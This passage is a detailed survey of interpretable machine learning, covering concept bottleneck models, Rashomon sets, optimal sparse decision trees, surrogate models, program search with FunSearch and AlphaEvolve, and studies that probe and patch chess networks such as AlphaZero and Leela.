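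Training both stages together encourages leakage, because the first stage can improve the final answers by putting extra information into the scores. A developer can instead train the second stage on people's yes-or-no labels, which don't contain that extra information. If the model then loses accuracy, this suggests that the list of concepts is missing something.

Measuring leakage requires knowing what each concept ought to be. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that very few real data sets include concept labels. It therefore introduces artificial data sets in which a researcher can choose the concepts, control the quality of the labels, and find out whether a failure comes from the model or the data. Chess endgames had the same advantage for studying decision trees.

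*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained on labelled concepts for five properties, including leakage and the purity of each concept. It uses a different set of tests for models that find concepts without labels, and that set does not include leakage. This is a serious gap, because a concept's name most needs checking when a machine has proposed the concept.

### Concepts proposed by language models

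Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so researchers have used language models to suggest them. In *Language in a Bottle* (2023), Yue Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for sentences describing each class. They selected a varied set that helped to separate the classes, and used a second model to score how well each sentence fitted each image. With one training example per class, the resulting classifier was 11.7% more accurate than an opaque classifier built on the same image model. With more examples, the two were about equally accurate.

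In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Jean Feng and colleagues have a language model repeatedly propose a concept as a question about a case and answer it for the training examples. A statistical procedure then keeps the concept or replaces it. This is close to how DUCE worked, except that in DUCE a person accepted or rejected each concept. The method did better than other readable models on images, text and tables, and in some settings better than opaque ones.

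By October 2026, bottleneck models could do without hand-labelled concepts and not lose accuracy, at least on some image tasks. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a model that learns from an opaque "teacher" and adds concepts in rounds, concentrating on cases where the two disagree. The model matched the teacher's accuracy on all six data sets and used fewer concepts than four other label-free methods on five of them. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

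High accuracy with a handful of concepts is much better evidence that the chosen concepts are useful than high accuracy with many. Suppose an image model describes each picture by 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. If there are 512 independent scores, a second stage that also uses weighted sums can recover all 512 numbers. It can then do whatever an opaque classifier of the same type could do, regardless of what the concepts are called. Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng showed in *VLG-CBM* (2024) that even randomly chosen concepts can give high accuracy if there are enough of them.

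It is still not evidence that people can use them. Some researchers now have models judge the explanations. *CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a panel of language models that can interpret images and have been adjusted to agree with people. This is cheaper than a trial with readers, but in the experiment on finding electrical faults, model judges preferred explanations that then showed no sign of helping people learn. To test a proposed concept, a researcher could give people its name and a few examples, then ask them to mark whether it is present in new images. If their answers disagree with the model's scores, either the name is wrong or people cannot recognise the concept.

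### When a concept has no familiar name

A machine-made concept may be accurate and useful to a program without matching any existing word. Muggleton and colleagues tested how much a name matters by giving 78 cognitive science students short logic programs about family relations. Each program called its main relation "p", so students had to work out that it meant, for example, "grandparent". Some versions also contained an invented helper relation, "p1", which meant "parent". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the main relation.

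| Relation | Average score if named correctly | Average score if named incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who found the right name did better every time. This does not prove that the name helped them, because students who are good at logic would probably do well on both tasks. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote names for the relations on their papers before answering, although nobody had asked them to, which hints that the names did help.

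The benefit of the helper relation was much less clear. It cuts the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, to three, and from 96 symbols to 24. Yet the researchers found only a marginal improvement in scores (p = 0.09), and only among students who saw meaningless names throughout and named the relations after answering. The shorter definition is a large gain for a program like DUCE, which searches for compression, but it may be of little help to a reader who does not know what the new term means.

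When no familiar name fits a concept, a developer should therefore be wary of borrowing one that nearly does. "Adjacent" misdescribed CIGOL's two pairs of ranks, and "red wing" would misdescribe a score that also identifies the species. A neutral label with a short definition is harder to read at first but does not mislead readers.

People can learn such labels if they are worth the effort. One of the masters who commented on the endgame of queen against two bishops explained much of the play through the "Lolli position", an arrangement of Black's king and bishops that holds the draw. The name goes back to analysis from the 1760s and doesn't describe the arrangement. It is useful because players can recognise the position and know that White must stop Black from reaching it.

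## Looking for an equally accurate model that people can read

If a simple model can replace an opaque one, nobody needs to name the opaque model's concepts. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that one often can when the data form a table of meaningful attributes, such as a person's age or number of previous loans. On such data, complex and simple models usually differ little in accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1%. Rudin's team gained more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

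### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. Many models fit about equally well, and some of them may be simple. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. The name comes from a Japanese film in which several people give different accounts of the same killing. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the formula:

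R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

Here F is the family of models, f\* is the best model in it, L is the loss (such as the error rate) and ε is the margin. If the best model has an error rate of 26% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model in F with an error rate of 28% or less.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with credit records from the American scoring company FICO. The task is to predict from 23 attributes whether a person will default on a loan.

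| Model | Accuracy on test cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
| One decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between test samples, about two points. FICO had released the records for a competition to explain opaque models, and the organisers had not expected a readable model to be as accurate.

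The mathematical argument assumes that every complex model in the family has a simple counterpart that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large and its models vary widely, it can then contain several of these counterparts.

Rudin and colleagues attribute many large Rashomon sets to noise, or chance in the outcomes. Two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, and then no model can predict both correctly. A very complex model partly learns this noise and does worse on new cases, so developers have to simplify it anyway. Among simpler models, a larger share is nearly as accurate as the best one.

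Chess endgames have no such noise, and the rule that determines their true values may be complicated. Rudin and colleagues recognise that the Rashomon set can be extremely small here. Their argument is therefore stronger for loans and hospital readmissions than for the endgames that Quinlan and Shapiro studied.

A readable model in the set also does not explain the other models. When Rudin and colleagues shuffled the values of one attribute, an external risk score, among the applicants, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Someone who reads the additive model learns how it works, but not why a lender's boosted trees refused an applicant.

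### Finding the best small tree

A simple model may exist without being easy to find. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, look for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and two candidate trees.

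| Tree | Errors | Error rate | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 120 | 0.12 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 12 leaves | 60 | 0.06 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 0.18 |

The 4-leaf tree has the lower total, although it makes twice as many errors, because the larger tree's eight extra leaves add 0.08 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.06. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, the larger tree would have the lower total, 0.12 compared with 0.14. The totals are equal when the penalty is 0.06 ÷ 8 = 0.0075. The developer has to choose the penalty by judging how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree.

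Checking every tree is impossible. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 9 × 10²⁸ trees up to four tests deep. The program instead uses branch and bound, which discards whole groups of trees once it can prove that none of them beats the best tree so far. If that tree's total is 0.16, the program can apply the following rules:

- It ignores trees with 16 or more leaves, because their penalty alone is at least 0.16.
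- It works on partly built trees in which some leaves are final. Suppose one has six leaves and its final leaves already misclassify 90 cases. Its total is at least 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, and any further split adds 0.01, so no extension can beat 0.16.
- It never splits a group of fewer than 20 cases. A leaf labelled with the majority class of 19 cases makes at most nine errors, so splitting it saves at most 0.009 and costs at least 0.01.

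Clashes also help, because every tree must misclassify some of the clashing cases, which raises the lowest total any tree could reach. When the program has discarded every alternative, it has proved that no better tree exists for these training cases and this penalty, but the proof does not cover new cases.

ID3, by contrast, chooses one split at a time and never reconsiders it. Suppose a case belongs to a class when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either condition alone gives no information about the class. ID3 may therefore split first on an irrelevant attribute that happens to give a little information in the training data, and then have to test both conditions in each branch, producing a tree with eight leaves when four would be enough.

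*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal trees with greedy ones, which are built one split at a time, on 109 real data sets. Optimal trees were smaller and, on average, more accurate. Earlier studies had disagreed about accuracy mainly because some limited the depth of the trees and others did not. Without a limit, greedy trees could match or exceed the accuracy of optimal trees, but they remained larger. More training data did not close the gap in size.

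*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 79 two-class data sets and also found that optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones. However, the ordinary trees were slightly more accurate and took about a hundredth of the time to train. Both studies measured readability by counting leaves or nodes, but the experiments with readers showed that these counts are only a rough guide.

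A penalty also removes rare exceptions, even important ones. In Shapiro's ending with the pawn on a7, a penalty of 0.0003 would rule out every split in the tree for delayed skewers, which handles only about 0.05% of positions. A developer who needs the tree to handle such a case has to give errors on it more weight or require the tree to test for it.

Another solution is to let an expert choose from the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list every small tree within the margin for real data sets. A list made with it for one set of criminal records contained 1,365 trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists the trees in order, starting with the best. Shapiro wanted a tree that always tests for checkmate, and an expert could look for one in such a list.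 If the list had none, the expert would know that no small tree of that kind is within the margin.

### What readable models give up

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced this alternative:

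```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male then predict arrest within two years
else if age is 21-23 and there are 2-3 prior offences then predict arrest
else if there are more than three prior offences then predict arrest
else predict no arrest
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, the short rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. This is strong evidence against paying for a secret tool, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

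Later comparisons use additive models, which are more flexible than a short list of rules. An additive model gives each attribute value a score and adds up the scores, so a person can plot how the result changes with age, for example. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common models on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

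Some newer results agree. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an additive model called an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives. In the main comparison, the additive model scored 0.8430, two kinds of boosted trees scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, and a large pretrained network scored 0.8440. The paper treats differences below 0.005 as negligible, a threshold set in advance. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the pretrained network took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

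*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The researchers called the difference a real loss of accuracy. The additive model would belong to the Rashomon set with a margin of 0.02, but not with a margin of 0.01.

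The gap looks larger on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets with separate rankings for classification and for predicting numbers. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its overall ranking of 99 entries as of October 2026. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and one model beats another on a data set if its error is smaller. The last column below shows how much lower the error of the best entry on each data set was than the listed model's, averaged across data sets.

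| Model | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1220 | 21% |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% |

By the usual Elo formula, the explainable boosting machine should lose to XGBoost on about two data sets in three and to Kumo-Tabular on nearly 99 in 100. Kumo-Tabular is a newer type of model, trained in advance on many other tables, that classifies new cases from labelled examples without further training. Such models now lead the benchmark, so a readable model that only matches boosted trees is no longer close to the top.

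Elo ratings show which model wins, but not by how much. Raising AUC from 0.900 to 0.917 adds only 1.7 points but removes 17% of the remaining error. The lower-scoring model can therefore be described as either "almost as accurate" or "clearly worse", and the choice between the models should depend on the consequences of the additional errors.

Pretrained networks can also become somewhat easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces a network's last stage with a weighted average over the training cases. Accuracy on 55 data sets stayed within 0.12 points of that of a comparable opaque version. A user can see which training cases counted most towards an answer, but an opaque network still determines which cases are similar.

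### Where simple models fall well short

The simplest models fail badly on some data sets, which average scores don't show. On one of seven data sets in a table in *XNNTab* (2025), boosted trees scored 0.638, a single decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. On another, the same models scored 0.815, 0.787 and 0.782. A developer has to try the readable model on the actual problem, because Billa and colleagues found that measurable properties of a data set, such as its size, did not reliably predict which readable classifier would do best.

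*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many attributes. Chess has many such combinations. An additive model that scores the rook's file and the king's file separately cannot represent whether the two pieces are on the same file. Like the decision trees for illegal positions, it needs an attribute that compares the two files.

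Images and text lack ready-made attributes. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor clear. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images and that readability is harder to define there. Rudin suggests using a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the throat of a particular sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones researchers derived them from. A person can see which two throats the network matched, but not why it matched them.

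Full chess has both problems. It has no noise that would make many simple models equally good, and nobody has found a set of attributes that lets a small tree play as well as the best programs, which use neural networks together with deep search.

### Imitating an opaque model

If no simple model fits the data well enough, or only the opaque model's answers are available, a developer can train a surrogate. The developer runs the opaque model on many cases, records its answers and trains a decision tree to predict them. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the opaque model.

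Rudin and colleagues expect fitting a simple model to an opaque model's answers to be harder than fitting one to the original data. The original outcomes contain noise that no model can predict, so a simple model loses little by ignoring it. But an opaque model's answers follow a fixed and possibly complicated rule, and a simple tree fails to match those answers wherever it leaves out part of the rule. A developer who has the original data should therefore try a readable model first.

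A fidelity of 95% can be misleading. Suppose a lender's model refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with the model in 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%, but it explains none of the refusals. Another surrogate might refuse 60 people, only 30 of whom the model refused. It also has a fidelity of 95%, because it refuses 30 people the model approved and approves 20 the model refused. Reporting fidelity separately for each class reveals both failures, since the first surrogate matches none of the model's refusals and the second matches 60% of them.

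A surrogate's fidelity to a model doesn't determine its accuracy. If a model with two classes is right in 90% of cases and a surrogate agrees with it in 95%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if all the disagreements fall on the model's correct answers, to 95%, if they all fall on its mistakes.

A surrogate can match the original model's predictions almost perfectly and still use different attributes. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to combine its information in a nonlinear way, so the linear model could have used race to compensate for the nonlinearity it could not capture.

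*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives a more favourable view. It reports that predictors built from an opaque model's explanations were nearly as accurate as the model itself on the data sets tried. It also describes a programming error worth checking for, which reversed the direction of every effect. LIME, a tool that fits a simple surrogate around a single case, returned its results in a form that was easy to read the wrong way round. The researchers now run LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one attribute and check that the explanation shows this.

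### Trees that choose actions

Surrogates are also possible for programs that act, such as game players and robot controllers. The rule by which such a program chooses an action in each situation is its policy. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards, and the result is often a neural network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which turns such a network into a decision tree:

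1. The network plays and VIPER records the situations that arise. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. The network supplies its preferred action for every recorded situation.
3. VIPER draws a training set from all the situations so far, choosing those in which a wrong action is costly more often.
4. A standard learning program induces a new tree, and the next round begins.

VIPER has the tree play during training because one small mistake can lead to situations that the network would never have reached, and the tree must learn what to do in them. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

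The third step deals with the weakness of plain fidelity, which is that two trees with the same fidelity can perform very differently, depending on where they disagree with the network. *MAVIPER* (2022) explains that the weight of a situation is its value under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action available. If three actions are worth 1, 1 and 0, the weight is 1. If all three are worth 1, the weight is 0, because the choice of action makes no difference.

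VIPER's trees were suitable for automatic checking, but according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they can grow too deep for anyone to work through. That paper offers trees that people can edit. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER also does not find the best balance between size and performance.

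A more basic difficulty is that the network may have learned a policy no reasonable tree can imitate, even though a tree could represent a different policy well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) therefore changes the learning problem so that the program learns a tree from the start. This applies Rudin's advice to actions by looking for a good simple policy instead of simplifying a complicated one.

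### Searching for programs

A readable model can be an ordinary computer program as well as a tree or a sum of scores, and language models have made it practical to search for one. In January 2024, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature*. One of their problems was to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line. A language model wrote many versions of a short function that ranks the points. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would put three on a line, and the language model wrote new versions based on the functions that led to larger sets.

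In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A list of the points would also have broken the record, but without explaining anything. The developers wrote that programs tend to be easier to interpret than such raw solutions, so experts can learn from a result and improve the next search. They noticed that the ranking function checked whether the same number appeared in mirror-image places in a point's coordinates, and they used this pattern to construct the set directly by hand, without the function.

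AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the method to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, has language models modify them, and runs each new version to score it numerically. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve modifies existing code because language models improve a working program much more reliably than they write one from nothing.

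Alexander Novikov and colleagues developed AlphaEvolve, which produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They reported that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, but preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and because engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and install it more easily.

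The judgement that the code is readable comes from engineers who work with such systems, not from a test of whether other people can predict what the code will do. A program in plain Python can also be as hard to follow as Beal's 48 chess rules. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well, so a user who wants short ones has to include length in the score, much as Hu and colleagues penalize each leaf.

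Deciding what to score also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematical problems. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the goal until the search produced valid solutions. When a program scores well because a constraint is missing, an expert who can read its code is more likely to identify that constraint.

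## Studying a chess program stronger than its readers

Engineers who use AlphaEvolve get code they can read. The strongest chess programs don't give their users such code, because their moves come from huge tables or from networks with millions of numerical weights. Anyone who wants to learn from these programs has to study their moves or their internal activity.

### Learning from a perfect table

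Two international masters failed to beat Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook, an ending they were used to winning. But that was one demonstration at a conference, and it didn't show how much a determined specialist could learn from a table.

John Roycroft studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Players had assumed it was generally a draw until Thompson, at Roycroft's suggestion, computed a database of some 250 million positions, which showed that the bishops win from nearly all of them. Roycroft was not a master, but he edited a magazine on endgames. He had also played every move perfectly in a hard test in which Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett gave him won positions with rook against knight.

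Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint his description of the study. In October 1984 Roycroft began to prepare for a match against the database. He could use twelve sample lines already taken from it and any other aid, but not the database itself. After this first test he had unlimited access to the database and was tested again. The database listed every optimal move for any position and the number of moves left to the win, so the researchers could compare his play with perfect play.

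Roycroft could not master the whole ending, but he achieved at least partial mastery. The study had only one participant, and he had more practice before the second test, so any improvement could have come from practice as well as from the database. A second specialist who studied for the same amount of time without the database would have helped to separate the two effects.

Roycroft also tried to explain a longest win by dividing it into five phases. White first frees a king or bishop that is hemmed in. Black then retreats to a defensive formation near a corner, which two authors had described in 1851. White forces the black king out of this formation. The next phase lasts more than twenty moves and appears in no textbook. Roycroft wrote that it was marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could say when this phase began and ended, but not what White was doing in much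 of it.

The endgame of two bishops against queen was even harder. Thirteen people received a 71-move win to explain, and the three who replied disagreed about its phases. Michie and Hayes-Michie call all thirteen grandmasters, although only four have that title in their own list.

One of the three respondents asked how White would win if Black moved the king to c2 at move 33 or 34. A single line of play does not show this, and a player who does not know it cannot safely use the line. Another respondent, who had extra information from the computer about alternative moves, recognised many short manoeuvres, such as attacking the black pieces from two sides, but all of them were already known. It remained unclear how a player could find them in the right order.

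The same respondent thought the most important thing players learned from the computer was that White wins unless Black reaches the Lolli position. Players who know this will try to win where they might once have agreed to a draw. People can therefore learn from a database which result to play for, even when they cannot explain its moves.

Michie (1989) later argued that machine strategies are not necessarily explainable and that there are limits to the theories people can construct. The replies are consistent with this view but do not prove it. The respondents had one example of a long win, and the respondent who wrote the most wanted to see more examples.

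### How Stockfish lost its hand-written evaluation

No table can cover the whole game of chess, so programs look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. This estimate is called the evaluation. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, calculated it with a hand-written formula up to version 11. The formula added up scores for features such as king safety, the number of pawns and piece mobility, so a reader could see how much each feature contributed.

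Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has written extensively about chess programs, did not think that being able to read Stockfish's formula made the program a good teacher. In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), he said of the older versions that "a lot of what it sees immediately is wrong". Most of Stockfish's strength came from searching millions of positions, which corrected the formula's mistakes, but that search was too large for anyone to follow.

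A small neural network, of a type that first appeared in 2018 for the Japanese game shogi, replaced the formula. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to use in a deep search on an ordinary processor.

The Stockfish developers adopted such a network in version 12, released in September 2020, because it made the program much stronger. They reported that version 12 would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost. In a game pair, the programs play the same opening twice and swap colours. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the ratio does not measure the network's contribution alone. The developers kept the formula for a shrinking share of positions and removed it in version 16.1, released in February 2024.

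Sadler thought that people could learn more from a program that evaluates positions better and needs less search. His example was Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program based on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Sadler estimated that Leela would play at the level of a strong international master even if it did not look ahead.

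To understand a position, Sadler has programs play many games from it and looks for what the successful games have in common. He might find, for example, that one side has to exchange queens. He also tried DecodeChess, a tool that explains Stockfish's analysis in words, and found that it mixed one very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. Sadler's method needs an expert to recognise which patterns matter, and even an expert can only notice patterns that show up in the moves.

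### Reading concepts from a network's activity

Researchers can also look inside the network. When it processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. Researchers can train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a known concept, such as whether a player is in check, from these numbers. The usual kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

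Developers build named concepts into a concept bottleneck model, but researchers can also use a probe to look for concepts in a network that was not designed around them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves and for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written formula, the kind of formula that the network had replaced. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's million-step training.

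A probe can score highly even if the network has not learned the concept, because some concepts are easy to predict from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the network's input and on the activity of an untrained network with random weights. For many concepts, both sets of probes scored poorly. Scores for the trained network began to rise at around 32,000 training steps, and most of the increase occurred in the first ten of its twenty layers. AlphaZero had learned to compute information matching human concepts, although it was trained without human games.

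One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Probes predicted this more accurately from later layers, which suggests that the network looks ahead at least a little.

McGrath and colleagues then checked which concepts were related to AlphaZero's evaluation. When they predicted the evaluation from the number of each kind of piece, the relative values of the pieces approached the ones beginners learn. They also tested "imbalance", a Stockfish measure based on the combination of pieces each side has. Probes could find it in the early layers but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation.

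A probe can therefore find information that the network does not use. Suppose one number in an early layer records whose turn it is, but no later layer depends on it. A probe could read whose turn it is from that number with 100% accuracy, yet changing the number would never change a move. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes show correlation, not causation.

Researchers can also probe only for concepts they have already defined. McGrath and colleagues used another method to break AlphaZero's activity into recurring patterns without naming them in advance. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

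### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing the activity that carries it and seeing whether the output changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with the part of Leela that proposes moves. They switched off the program's search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares.

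The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it chooses the knight's move.

A probe predicted White's second move, two ply after the first, with 92% accuracy. A probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network managed only 15%, so the result did not come from the probe alone. The researchers then tested whether the information mattered, using a technique called activation patching:

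1. They ran the network on a puzzle and recorded how likely it was to choose the correct move.
2. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's activity on the changed position.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed position.
4. They measured how much less likely the correct move had become.

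The square where White's second move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the one they had altered and the one where White's first move lands. For those squares, the average effect was only equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

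They also found a single connection that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the number for this connection to zero reduced the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same component to zero had a much smaller effect.

These interventions are better evidence that the network looks ahead than the probe's accuracy is. However, Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that had one clearly best line and that the network had solved. They did not test whether it compares several lines, as a search does, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) identified further components involved in looking ahead in the same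 network.

### Solutions that the network discards

A component that influences the output may not determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They passed each layer's activity straight to the final step, which turns activity into a choice of move. This showed which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer.

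In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The researchers called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. Almost half had solutions that ended in checkmate.

The network had still looked ahead in these positions. Probes predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and patching had similar but somewhat smaller effects. Someone who relied on either test would have expected the network to find the winning move, but it played a different one.

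In 87% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers contain a learned preference for safe play. Such a preference would help in most games, and the last layers clearly make the network stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had an Elo rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer only 1670.

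To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activity near the end of the network in a direction that made the opponent's threats count for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the choice of move. It is weaker evidence that the change only let the network play solutions it had already found, because the altered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer before the change. Some of the improvement may have come from generally more aggressive play, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The result does not show that the altered network would win more games.

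Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training might have taught Leela to reject these moves. The network learns to imitate the moves that a search favours. When they ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. Training would therefore have rewarded the correct move, and the complete program finds it if given enough time to search. But a person who studied the network alone could still learn the wrong move from it.

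### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

Probing for human concepts can't reveal ideas that people don't already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version was more likely to have learned something unusual there.

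For each position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers compared the network's activity along the chosen line with its activity along clearly worse ones. They then looked for a set of weights, with as few non-zero values as possible, that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, and they treated this set as a concept.

A tiny example shows the idea. Suppose that a layer has only three numbers:

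| Line of play | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rejected | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives the chosen line a score of 0.9 and the rejected line 0.3. The concept is then whatever the second number represents. Schut and colleagues used one layer with 16,384 numbers among others, and each concept had to fit several steps and several rejected lines. They also reversed the comparison to allow for concepts that the chosen line avoids.

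This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers first removed those that could not be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions that fitted the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. Students improved more when they trained on positions that shared a concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

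The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

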